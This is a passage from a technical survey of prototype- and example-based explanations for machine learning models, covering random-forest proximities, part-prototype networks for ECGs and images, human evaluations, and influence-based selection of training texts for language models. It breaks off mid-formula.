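Suppose a forest of five trees trains on the seven points on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 7 and class B at 4, 5 and 6. Three of the trees happen to draw samples without the point at 7. They split the line once, at 3, and label everything above the split as B. The other two trees draw the point at 7, so they add a second split at 6.5 and label everything above that as A. The points at 6 and 7 share a leaf in three of the five trees, which gives them a proximity of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4. The forest labels the point at 7 as B, by three votes to two.

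The points at 0, 1 and 2 share a leaf in every tree, so the distance between any two of them is zero. The same is true of 4, 5 and 6. With this distance, k-medoids can pick any one point from each group of three, for a total distance of 0.4. Under ordinary distance, 1 and 5 were the best choices because they are in the middle of their groups. The forest treats all the points in a group alike, so 0 and 4 represent its behaviour just as well, although they represent the data less well.

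Exact ties are less common in larger forests. *Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014) explains that proximity becomes smoother as the number of trees grows, because it can take more values. Proximity also depends on tree depth, since shallow trees have fewer leaves and more cases land in the same one.

The leaves also give each case an embedding, which is a list with one entry for each leaf in the forest. An entry is 1 if the case reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. The five trees have 12 leaves in total, so each list has 12 entries. The points at 6 and 7 each have five 1s, three of which are in the same positions. Their inner product is therefore 3, and dividing by the number of trees gives 0.6 again. Proximity is thus a kernel, and MMD-critic could use it. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows that most later versions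 of proximity differ only in how they weight these entries. The lists are nearly all zeros, so software can skip pairs of cases that share no leaf.

### From medians to real cases

Breiman and Adele Cutler's original software included a rule for finding prototypes. Kuchar (2026) quotes it in *RFX-Fuse*, which describes a modern version of the software. For each class, the rule finds the case with the most members of that class among its k nearest neighbours, measured by proximity. The prototype is the median of each feature among those neighbours, and the 25th and 75th percentiles show how stable the median is. For categorical features, the prototype uses the most frequent value instead, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language. To find a second prototype for the class, the rule repeats the process without the first k neighbours.

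A set of medians, like a list of the most common features, may not describe any real case. Showing the case at the centre of the neighbourhood avoids this. Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) tested this form of the rule, with one prototype per class, in an early version of *Tree Space Prototypes*. On diabetes data, the two prototypes classified 71% of test cases correctly, compared with 75% for six prototypes from k-medoids. On glass data with six classes, accuracy was only 40%. Bien and Tibshirani's set-cover method, using the forest's distance, reached 70% on the glass data but kept 119 of the 128 training cases as prototypes.

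The full version of *Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Soloviev and colleagues, 2020) returned to k-medoids. Its method, SM-A, sums the forest distances from each case to the closest prototype of its own class. At each step it selects the case, from any class, that lowers this total most, so a varied class can receive more prototypes than a uniform one. The search starts from imaginary prototypes at the maximum distance of 1 from every case. Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction from that starting total.

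They also tried a simpler rule that adds whichever case most improves the accuracy of the nearest-prototype classifier. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, with the number of prototypes in brackets:

| Dataset | Forest | SM-A, forest distance | Accuracy rule, forest distance | SM-A, ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.92 | 0.92 (11) | 0.90 (4) | 0.88 (18) |
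| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.77 (4) | 0.77 (5) | 0.68 (3) |
| Reoffending | 0.56 | 0.57 (15) | 0.68 (5) | 0.52 (51) |
| Heart procedure | 0.68 | 0.68 (9) | 0.66 (12) | 0.60 (8) |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.97 | 0.97 (163) | 0.97 (18) | 0.93 (377) |
| Guitars and mandolins | 0.81 | 0.79 (15) | 0.83 (3) | 0.88 (6) |

SM-A did better with the forest's distance than with ordinary distance on five of the six datasets. On the sixth it did nine points worse, but that is a difference of roughly four images in a test set of about 43. On the digits, the accuracy rule scored well with 18 prototypes, where SM-A used 163, but its prototypes lay along the border between the 4s and the 9s and, as with the condensation methods, were poor examples of either numeral. The average distance from an image to its nearest prototype was 0.61, compared with 0.23 for SM-A.

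Tan and colleagues also selected prototypes for gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Some trees contribute more to the prediction than others, so the distance gives them more weight. On the 4s and 9s, the boosted trees and the random forest were both 97% accurate but led to different prototypes. A method that used only the images would have chosen the same prototypes for both models.

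### A-PETE's stopping rule

SM-A requires the user to set the number of prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2024), in *A-PETE*, automated this choice. A-PETE runs the same greedy search and, according to its pseudocode, compares the sizes of the last two improvements in total distance. It stops when

|previous gain − latest gain| / latest gain < α

where α is 0.05 by default.

On five of six datasets, A-PETE kept 5 to 19 prototypes, whose accuracy was within two percentage points of the forest's. On the sixth, the Compass data on reoffending, 23 prototypes scored 0.32 against the forest's 0.66. SM-A scored 0.30 there with 20 prototypes, so the stopping rule probably did not cause the low score.

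The rule stops adding prototypes when the gains level off, even if they are still large. If the first prototype reduces the total distance by 100 and the second by 98, A-PETE stops, even though a third might be almost as useful. If each gain is half the previous one (100, 50, 25 and so on), the difference is always 100% of the newer gain, so the rule never takes effect, however small the gains become. The user must also still set α, which Karolczak and Stefanowski lowered to 0.01 for two datasets on which the default gave poor results.

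### Accuracy is not agreement

A prototype set can be as accurate as a forest without being faithful to it. On the diabetes data, A-PETE's prototypes and the forest both had an accuracy of 0.73. Each was therefore wrong on 27 cases out of 100, but these could be different cases, so the two could disagree on as many as 54. Higher accuracy isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Tan and colleagues' four diabetes prototypes had an accuracy of 0.77 and the forest had 0.72, so the prototypes must sometimes disagree with the forest.

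A more direct measure is agreement, the share of new cases for which the nearest prototype gives the same label as the forest. Karolczak and Stefanowski reported it in 2026 for six datasets. They compared the prototypes with three simple models trained to imitate the forest: naive Bayes, logistic regression and a single decision tree. The last column is for greedy k-medoids with the same number of prototypes in each class:

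| Dataset | Best simple model | A-PETE | K-medoids per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 83.3% | 78.7% | 93.2% |
| Rain in Australia | 93.2% | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Breast cancer | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes | 89.0% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Airline passengers | 91.3% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Wine quality | 70.5% | 76.0% | 79.8% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the highest agreement on the test data. The prototypes also have an advantage over the simple models, because finding the nearest prototype requires running the new case through the forest to see which leaves it reaches. A person comparing two patients in a table cannot see the leaves and may match the new patient to a different prototype.

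Breiman's proximity imperfectly reflects what the forest has learned. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, predicted each case's label by a vote of all the other training cases, weighted by proximity. If proximity captured what the forest had learned, this vote would reproduce the forest's predictions. On training cases from a diabetes dataset, the vote's error rate differed by 14.8 percentage points from the forest's, which was estimated by predicting each case using only trees that had not trained on it.

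The discrepancy arises because trees usually grow until each leaf contains training cases of only one class. A tree that trains on two cases from different classes therefore separates them, however similar they are. In the five-tree forest, the split at 6.5 exists only because two trees trained on the label of the point at 7. In the three trees that did not, the point at 7 shares a leaf with the point at 6.

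RF-GAP, an alternative from Rhodes and colleagues, uses only the trees that did not train on the case. Each of these trees divides one vote equally among the training cases in the leaf that the case reaches. Rhodes and colleagues prove that the weighted votes match the forest's predictions for its training cases. On 19 datasets, the only differences came from random tie-breaking.

This result applies to a vote of all the training cases, so a short list of prototypes can still lose information. RF-GAP is also asymmetric: the similarity of 7 to 6 can differ from that of 6 to 7. So it is not a kernel, and MMD-critic could not use it without modification. SM-A and A-PETE use Breiman's version. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) considers RF-GAP, among other distances, for finding prototypes and criticisms.

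### Predicting what a forest will say about cars

Tan and colleagues tested simulatability with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The model predicted whether a car was fuel-efficient, defined as getting more than 19 miles per gallon on the highway. Some participants saw prototypes, and the others saw plots of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for 13 cars, two of which were checks of attention and ability. Excluding people who failed either check left 42 participants.

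People shown prototypes predicted the model's output correctly 79% of the time, compared with 72% for people shown Shapley values. The p-value was 0.035 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an advantage in the expected direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07. The gap amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per person, and the two groups were about equally confident.

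One participant in the prototype group concluded that the model "seems to think" cars with smaller engines are more efficient. That is a useful insight into the model, but most people would guess the same about cars in general. The study had no group without an explanation, so it does not show how much of the 79% came from the prototypes. It also had no group with prototypes chosen by ordinary distance, so the forest's distance may have contributed nothing.

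### Alike parts

A prototype shows which case the forest treats as similar, but not which features made the two cases similar. Two patients may match on most columns of a table yet share leaves because of only two columns. *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025) marks the features that matter both to a case and to its nearest prototype, and calls them "alike parts". These marks resemble those on the recipe prototypes, but they depend on a trained model.

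The method first scores how much each feature contributed to the forest's prediction for the case, and does the same for the prototype. It uses SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. It then squares the scores and divides them by their total, so that each set adds up to 1. Finally, it multiplies the case's share for each feature by the prototype's share, and marks the features whose product is above average. For an apple and its prototype in a dataset on fruit quality, the published scores give:

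| Feature | Share for the apple | Share for the prototype | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.234 |
| Sweetness | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.049 |
| Size | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.013 |

The products for the other four features are below 0.001, so the average over all seven is 0.042. Only ripeness and sweetness are above this average. The paper's table also marks size, but its weights do not follow from the paper's formula.

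The name "alike parts" is also a little misleading, because the features are similar in importance but may have quite different values. In one diabetes example, the method marks glucose and age, among other features, as alike for a 36-year-old with a glucose reading of 102 and a 51-year-old prototype with a reading of 125. Squaring the scores also removes their signs, so a feature can count as alike even if it pushed the two predictions in opposite directions. The 2026 version makes squaring optional.

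A feature can matter for the similarity without mattering for the prediction, because it can decide which of two leaves a case reaches even if both leaves give the same answer. Kuchar's "proximity importance" measures a feature's effect on the similarity by replacing its value in one case with the value from a randomly chosen case and counting how often the original case moves to a different leaf. This is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it still scores one case at a time and does not explain why a particular pair of cases ended up in the same leaves.

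Karolczak and Stefanowski also use importance to choose the prototypes. For each case, their objective takes the lowest value, over all the prototypes, of

distance + β × shared importance

where shared importance is the sum of the products described above. The method looks for the prototypes that make the total over all cases as small as possible. If two prototypes are both 0.4 away from a case, with shared importance of 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 1, their costs are 0.7 and 0.5. The objective therefore prefers the prototype that has less in common with the case. The researchers intend this term to make the prototypes more diverse in their important features, but it works against finding alike parts, which depend on overlap. In their 2025 experiments, the overlap nevertheless tended to rise with β, which is the opposite of what the formula suggests.

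The 2025 paper reported large gains from the extra term. On the breast cancer data, for example, the accuracy of A-PETE's prototypes rose from 0.488 to 0.798. In the 2026 experiments, with more thorough tuning, A-PETE agreed with the forest on every breast cancer test case even without the extra term, so poor settings may explain much of the earlier gain. Across the 18 combinations of dataset and selection method in 2026, the better of two versions with importance raised agreement with the forest in ten, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in four. The overall improvement was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.068).

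The 2025 paper's abstract says that alike parts improve "user comprehension", but the study had no human participants. The 2026 paper calls this benefit a hypothesis that still needs testing with people.

### From leaves to neural-network embeddings

Neural networks have no leaves, so Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest replacing the forest distance with the distance between embeddings from the network's penultimate layer. K-medoids can then run as before. This does not change the network, whereas part-prototype networks make comparison with stored examples part of the prediction.

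Embedding distance is an imperfect guide to a network's predictions because the final layer may ignore some differences between embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the final layer uses only the first. Then (1, 0) and (1, 9) get the same output although they are nine units apart, while (1, 0) and (2, 0) are only one unit apart but may get different outputs. Prototypes chosen by embedding distance therefore need the same check for agreement with the model as those chosen by forest distance.

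The embedding also has to come from the model being explained. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) selects examples from the same set of images using two networks, to compare what each treats as typical, representative or diverse. ResNet-50 builds up its representation from small patches, while ViT-B/16 relates all parts of the image to each other. Prototypes chosen with ViT-B/16's embedding could give a good overview of the data, but they would not show which images a classifier based on ResNet-50 treats as alike.

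For the guitars and mandolins, Tan and colleagues trained their forest on features from a ResNet-50 network instead of raw pixels, so the borrowed embedding is part of the model being explained. The forest's distance reflects how the forest uses those features. If ResNet-50 represents a guitar and a mandolin almost identically, the forest's distance between them will probably be small too, and the prototypes will not show which of the two models is responsible for the similarity.

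## Electrocardiograms: prototypes learned with and without diagnostic labels

A part-prototype network makes predictions by comparing pieces of the input with stored pieces of training examples. The prototypes that explain a random forest, by contrast, play no part in its predictions and can be inconsistent with them. The best-known part-prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 for tasks such as telling bird species apart. Researchers have since adapted it to electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, where a doctor may want to see a past case that supports a diagnosis.

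### From learned vectors to pieces of real examples

ProtoPNet turns an image into a grid of embeddings, one for each region. It stores vectors, usually ten per class, with as many dimensions as an embedding. For each vector, it finds the most similar region of the image and records that similarity, called the activation. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations and predicts the class with the highest score.

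Training adjusts the embeddings and the vectors together. It penalises wrong predictions, images with no vector close to any of their regions, and images close to the vectors of other classes (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*). The last two penalties resemble what Bien and Tibshirani wanted for handwritten digits, but they apply to learned vectors instead of selected images.

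At this stage each vector is a list of numbers that people can't view as an image. A step called projection replaces each vector with the embedding of the most similar region in a training image of the same class. Each prototype then corresponds to part of a real example, such as the beak of a particular bird.

### A thousand patterns without a diagnosis

ProtoPNet needs labels from the start, and its prototypes suit only the classes in its training data. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) first learns prototype vectors from unlabelled ECGs, then uses labels to assign them to diagnoses.

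The study used about 8.1 million ECGs from 1.6 million patients. Each recording lasts ten seconds, and the method cuts it into 19 overlapping one-second windows. The method learns 1,000 vectors and can describe any recording by 1,000 activations, one per vector. Each activation is the highest similarity between its vector and any of the recording's windows.

The training signal is a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for giving two ECGs from the same patient similar activations, and ECGs from different patients different ones. After a small extra network has processed the activations, the loss for one recording is

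−log( e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(similarity/τ) over all other recordings in the batch )

where s is its similarity to the other recording from the same patient, and a smaller τ makes differences in similarity count for more. For example, take a batch of two patients with two recordings each, and let τ be 0.5. If a recording has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other two, the loss is about 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, it is 1.10.

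A second term spreads the vectors out, so that they do not all learn the same pattern:

−average over the vectors of log(distance to the nearest other vector)

Halving a vector's distance to its nearest neighbour adds 0.69 to its share of this penalty, which grows without limit as the distance between two vectors approaches zero. The diversity term for criticisms in MMD-critic works similarly.

This stage uses no diagnoses, but it does require information about which recordings belong to the same patient. The pairing may also influence what the vectors encode, because a lasting fault in the heart's wiring should appear in both recordings, while an occasional extra beat may appear in only one.

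### Assigning patterns to diagnoses

To use the vectors on a labelled dataset, Song and colleagues score every vector against every diagnosis:

score = (average activation with the diagnosis − average activation without it) / typical spread of the activations

They then assign 14 vectors to each diagnosis, never using a vector twice, to maximize the total score. Choosing the best remaining vectors for each diagnosis in turn could give a lower total. Suppose each diagnosis needs only one vector, and vector 1 scores 2.0 for diagnosis A and 1.8 for B, vector 2 scores 1.5 and 0.2, and vector 3 scores 0.1 and 0.3. Assigning vector 1 to A leaves vector 3 as the best choice for B, for a total of 2.3. Assigning vector 2 to A and vector 1 to B raises the total to 3.3. Unlike set cover, this problem has a fast exact solution.

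The method must fill every place, even if no remaining vector suits the diagnosis. This matters most for PTB-XL, a dataset with 71 labels, because filling 14 places for each label uses 994 of the method's 1,000 vectors.

Projection then replaces each vector with the most similar one-second window from a training recording that has the vector's assigned diagnosis. Finally, a logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum classifier, learns to predict each diagnosis from the similarities to all the prototypes.

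Some evidence suggests that the vectors capture medical patterns before any labels are used. Song and colleagues assigned vectors to three datasets independently, and all three received the same one for right bundle branch block, a fault in electrical conduction to the right side of the heart. Among the original unlabelled recordings, the closest match to this vector was an ECG from a patient with that condition. They present this as a single case study.

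### Six datasets and 256 labels

Song and colleagues tested two versions of ProtoSSL. The frozen version keeps the network and vectors as they were after the unlabelled training. The fine-tuned version uses the diagnoses to train both further between assignment and projection. The main baseline is a part-prototype network trained from scratch on each dataset's labels.

The measure is the probability that a random recording with a diagnosis gets a higher score than a random one without it, averaged over the diagnoses. Guessing gives 0.5. The first number in each cell is for the full training set, which has between 8,192 and 78,470 recordings, and the second is for 256 recordings (273 for PTB-XL):

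| Dataset | Fine-tuned | Frozen | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.819 / 0.739 | 0.810 / 0.701 | 0.805 / 0.702 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (diagnoses and outcomes) | 0.813 / 0.728 | 0.806 / 0.662 | 0.805 / 0.655 |
| ZZU pECG (children's heart conditions) | 0.815 / 0.719 | 0.776 / 0.734 | 0.790 / 0.658 |
| PTB-XL (ECG findings) | 0.911 / 0.768 | 0.881 / 0.752 | 0.900 / 0.618 |
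| CinC Georgia (ECG findings) | 0.883 / 0.727 | 0.845 / 0.709 | 0.862 / 0.643 |
| CODE-15% (ECG findings and mortality) | 0.966 / 0.815 | 0.949 / 0.790 | 0.962 / 0.673 |

With all the labels, the fine-tuned version did best on every dataset, but its lead over training from scratch was at most 0.025. The frozen version was slightly ahead of training from scratch on two datasets and behind on four. Unlabelled pretraining helped much more when labels were scarce. With about 256 recordings, fine-tuning beat training from scratch by 0.037 to 0.150. But on the children's ECGs the frozen version did better still, so fine-tuning on very few labels can hurt performance.

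Song and colleagues also pretrained a network on the same 8.1 million ECGs with 20 diagnostic labels. With full training sets, ProtoSSL scored higher than this network on all six datasets, whether frozen or fine-tuned. But with 256 recordings from CODE-15%, whose labels largely overlap with those 20, the label-pretrained network scored 0.897 when frozen, compared with 0.815 for ProtoSSL. Labels in pretraining are therefore useful if they match the later task.

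Small training sets also limit the explanations. Some diagnoses had only one recording in the smallest sets, so all 14 of their prototypes had to be pieces of one patient's ECG, which may be unusual for the diagnosis.

The comparison with other prototype networks also leaves out stronger models. ECGFounder, a conventional network without prototypes, scored 0.930 on the full PTB-XL set. Another, ST-MEM, reached 0.943 with 256 recordings from CODE-15%. When Song and colleagues removed the prototype layer from their own network, its score on EchoNext rose from 0.810 to 0.824. They could close this gap with 83 prototypes per diagnosis instead of 14, but that makes 996 in total, far more than a doctor could look through.

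### Seven medical students compare the prototypes

To test whether people accept the prototypes, Song and colleagues recruited seven final-year medical students from one US school, all with formal training in reading ECGs. The students judged 20 cases from PTB-XL, five for each of four diagnoses: anterior heart attack, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, and premature ventricular contraction (a type of early extra beat).

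For each case, the students saw one prototype from the frozen version of ProtoSSL and one from the network trained from scratch with labels. They did not know which was which, and the order varied at random. They first judged each prototype alone, then beside the ECG that it was supposed to explain. These are the shares of "yes" answers, out of 140 for each figure:

| Question | ProtoSSL, frozen | Trained with labels | Difference (95% interval) |
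|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a good example of the diagnosis? | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Is this a convincing match? | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 points (5.0 to 25.0) |

When asked directly which prototype was the better example, the students chose ProtoSSL's in 45.7% of answers and the other network's in 17.9%. They called both good in the remaining 36.4%. For the matches, they preferred ProtoSSL's in 45.7% of answers, the other network's in 25.7%, both in 24.3% and neither in 4.3%.

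The p-value for each yes-or-no question was 0.0156, the lowest the test can give with seven students. It occurs only when all seven tend toward the same answer, so the result does not depend on one or two students with strong opinions. But the test accounts only for variation among students, not among ECGs. Another 20 ECGs could give a different margin, especially since the researchers chose cases with one clear pattern. The students also agreed only modestly on individual answers, with a chance-corrected score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

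ProtoSSL's advantage was not uniform either. In one heart attack case, all seven students accepted its prototype as a good example, and five accepted the other network's. When they saw the prototypes beside the patient's ECG, six found ProtoSSL's match convincing, while all seven found the other network's match convincing.

### Typical patterns and telling patterns

The students preferred the prototypes of the frozen version of ProtoSSL, although it was less accurate than the network trained from scratch (0.881 against 0.900 on the full PTB-XL set). Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels favours patterns that separate one diagnosis from another, even atypical ones, whereas training without labels favours patterns that recur in the data. The effect of labels would then be a milder form of what happens in condensation, which favours examples near class boundaries.

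The explanation is plausible, but a larger training set might also have produced clearer prototypes, even with labels. ProtoSSL learned its vectors from 8.1 million ECGs, while the other network was trained on only the 17,418 in PTB-XL's training set. Song and colleagues also pretrained a network with 20 labels on the same 8.1 million ECGs, which would have been the right comparison, but they did not include it in the student study.

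ProtoSSL's prototypes also depend a good deal on labels. The assignment step scores each vector by how well it separates recordings with a diagnosis from those without, so it too selects for discriminative patterns. Projection then uses only recordings with the matching diagnosis. The results therefore support learning the patterns before using labels, but not dropping labels altogether. Kim and colleagues' comparison of labelled and unlabelled selection on the postal digits can't settle the matter, because it measured accuracy and not whether the prototypes looked typical.

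Fine-tuning raises the score on PTB-XL to 0.911, but it trains the vectors with labels, which Song and colleagues suspect makes the prototypes less typical. The students did not judge the fine-tuned prototypes, so it is unclear whether a user can have both the higher accuracy and the better examples.

Students may also prefer textbook cases, while an experienced cardiologist might learn more from a less obvious one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of prototypes depend on expertise.

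### A royal beak is not enough

Supporters of part-prototype networks often describe their explanations as faithful by construction, because the prototypes on display are the ones that the network uses. But a network may use hundreds of prototypes and display only a few. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) examine this gap in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, starting with an imaginary network that has five prototypes and tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. Here are its weights, and the activations for two images:

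| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image 1, the emperor score is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47, and the royal score is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If it displays only the most active prototype, the explanation is that the image contains a royal beak, with an activation of 8.

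Image 2 has the same royal beak with the same activation, and the beak is again the most active prototype. But the two emperor prototypes are now much more active, so the emperor score is 137, while the royal score is still 115. The same explanation fits both images, although the network classifies them differently.

Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if it guarantees the prediction. A list of the most active prototypes implies that no unlisted prototype is more active than the last one listed. In the penguin example, two prototypes are enough. If the royal beak has an activation of 8 and the emperor's neck patch has 3, the other three activations must be between 0 and 3. The worst case for a royal penguin is 3 for the emperor beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the crests. The scores are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the prediction is still royal. The neck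 patch is evidence for the wrong species, but listing it makes the explanation sufficient because it limits how active the other emperor prototype can be.

Real networks needed far longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on seven image datasets and counted how many of the most active prototypes were needed to guarantee each prediction. The average was 8.8 for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for pets, 239 for birds and 897 for a collection of 100 everyday categories. Displays usually show ten prototypes. Wrong predictions needed longer lists than correct ones (141 prototypes compared with 12 for cars), so a long list might be a sign that a prediction is wrong.

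From these averages, Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations are misleading for their networks. That goes a little too far, since a few very long lists can raise an average, and even with an average of 12, many of the lists for correctly classified cars could have ten or fewer entries. The guarantee is also strict, because it must hold for every combination of activations, including those that no photograph would produce, such as a bird with strong features of both species. A list can fail this test and still be a good guide to the images the network will be used on.

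In a more lenient test, Davoodi and colleagues deleted all but the most active prototypes and checked whether the network still made the same prediction. With only the royal beak left, image 1 passes because royal wins by 80 to 0, but image 2 fails because the full network predicts an emperor. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet kept most of its predictions with relatively few prototypes. ProtoPool, a variant whose classes share prototypes, kept only 12% of its predictions with ten of its 202 prototypes and 39% with 100.

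Song and colleagues did not report either test for ProtoSSL. Its classifier for PTB-XL can use all 994 prototypes for every diagnosis, but the students saw one prototype at a time. On EchoNext, the classifier gave slightly more weight to a diagnosis's own prototypes than to the others. The same rise in similarity multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by a factor only about 3% larger when the prototype belonged to that diagnosis. Song and colleagues accept that the classifier also uses evidence other than the prototypes shown.

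### Whether people see the same likeness

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" also depends on whether people see the likeness. Davoodi and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using photographs of birds, cars and animals such as foxes and wolves. The workers judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of its subject, and whether it resembled the region that the network had matched it to. In a third task, they saw an image with its ten most active prototypes and guessed the network's prediction:

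| Network | Acceptable prototypes | Similar matches | Predictions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Even for the best network, people saw a similarity in fewer than half of the matches. Yet they easily guessed the predictions of most networks, probably because each prototype was shown with its class number and a confidence level. They could pick the number that appeared most often near the top without looking at the pictures. This was harder with ProtoPool, whose prototypes each came with three class numbers. The task also left out every image for which the top ten prototypes did not reproduce the network's prediction. High scores on this task are therefore weak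 evidence that the prototypes themselves explained anything.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns 1,024 kinds of image part, such as a wheel or a dog's nose, without class labels. Its study with 120 people used a task that they could not solve by counting labels. Participants saw examples of a part and picked the matching region of a new image from four options. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the other methods' best result, PIP-Net, and 53% for CFM. Guessing would give 25%. This supports the idea that patterns learned without labels can make sense to people, but the three methods differ in many ways besides their use of labels.

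A match may be poor because a single prototype responds to two different things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a remedy in which users flag such a prototype, sort its matching patches into two groups and judge whether the two resulting prototypes are more consistent.

None of these studies compared learned prototypes with examples chosen by an expert, so it is still unknown whether a cardiologist could find clearly better ECGs than ProtoSSL does. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made such a comparison for a program that drives a simulated racing car. Two groups of 25 people rated prototypes picked by people only slightly higher than those picked automatically.

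### When the network is wrong

The medical students saw only cases that both networks had diagnosed correctly. When a network is wrong, a convincing prototype could persuade a doctor to accept the mistake. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) examined this risk by having six radiologists judge whether 36 lung nodules on CT scans were malignant, with help from a network that was wrong on half of them.

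For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the network's prediction. For another third, they also saw its scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness. For the rest, they saw the scores and a prototype for each feature. The radiologists were most accurate with the prototypes when the network was right and least accurate with them when it was wrong. Their confidence in its wrong predictions tended to rise as the explanations grew longer.

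The study had only six wrong predictions in each condition, and each condition used different nodules, so some of the differences may come from how hard the nodules were. The radiologists also saw only a single flat image instead of the full scan, which may have made them more willing to trust the network. Even so, four of the six said that the prototypes made their work easier, an impression that would not have helped them notice when the prototypes misled them.

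## Language models: choosing a few training texts to explain an output

Unlike a part-prototype network, a language model that writes text has no fixed list of prototypes to show which training examples its explanations should use. To explain one of its outputs with examples, researchers estimate how much each training text affected that output and rank the whole training set by these estimates. They then have to choose a few of the ranked texts for people to read.

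### Influence scores and near-copies

The direct way to measure a text's effect is to train the model again without it and see how the output changes. That takes one training run per text, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write as

influence of text z on output q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which the model's prediction error on that text rises as the parameter increases. H is the Hessian, which describes how the training error curves around the final parameters. The Hessian of a language model is too large to invert, so all practical methods approximate it. The simplest leave it out, multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the products. A positive score means training on z also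 improved the prediction of q.

Suppose a model with only two parameters has explained how to boil an egg on a mountain, and the gradient for this output is (4, 3). Without the Hessian, the scores are:

| Training text | Gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Boiled-egg recipe, in three near-identical copies | (6, 0) | 24 each |
| Page on why water boils at a lower temperature at altitude | (0, 6) | 18 |
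| Page on car insurance | (0.3, −0.4) | 0 |

The top three texts are copies of the same recipe, so a reader who has seen one learns almost nothing from the other two. The page on altitude, which is relevant to the rest of the answer, ranks only fourth.

Outliers can also take up places on a short list, because some unusual texts get high scores for many unrelated outputs. *DIVINE* (2021) adds a diversity bonus to the influence scores to reduce redundancy in the list, but this bonus can favour outliers, as can MMD-critic's diversity term for criticisms.

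### Rebuilding the gradient of an output

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, by Schoenegger and Roth, introduces a score for the whole selection instead of for each text. The selection relevance score measures how well a weighted sum of the selected texts' gradients reproduces the gradient of the output:

score = squared length of g(q) / squared length of (g(q) − weighted sum)

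Over many outputs, the score is the average numerator divided by the average denominator. Schoenegger and Roth report it in decibels, which are ten times its base-10 logarithm. At 0 dB, the selection does no better than a gradient of all zeros. The weights can't be negative, which stops irrelevant texts from cancelling each other out, and they add up to 1, so readers can treat each weight as that text's share of the explanation.

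For the egg example, the score clearly favours the less redundant selection:

| Texts shown | Weighted sum | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the recipe | (6, 0) | 13 | 2.8 dB |
| One recipe and the altitude page | (3.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 17.0 dB |
| Car insurance page | (0.3, −0.4) | 25.25 | −0.04 dB |

The experiments used three small models: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5, with half a billion. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned each on Tülu 3, a collection of instructions with model answers. They then tried to explain 1,000 examples with sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 texts from a separate sample of about 86,600.

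Two methods, DataInf and LESS, ranked the texts by influence. A third, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the example and ignores the model. To get more representative sets, Schoenegger and Roth took the top 100 texts of a ranking and used greedy selection, scoring each candidate by

(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1 − λ)

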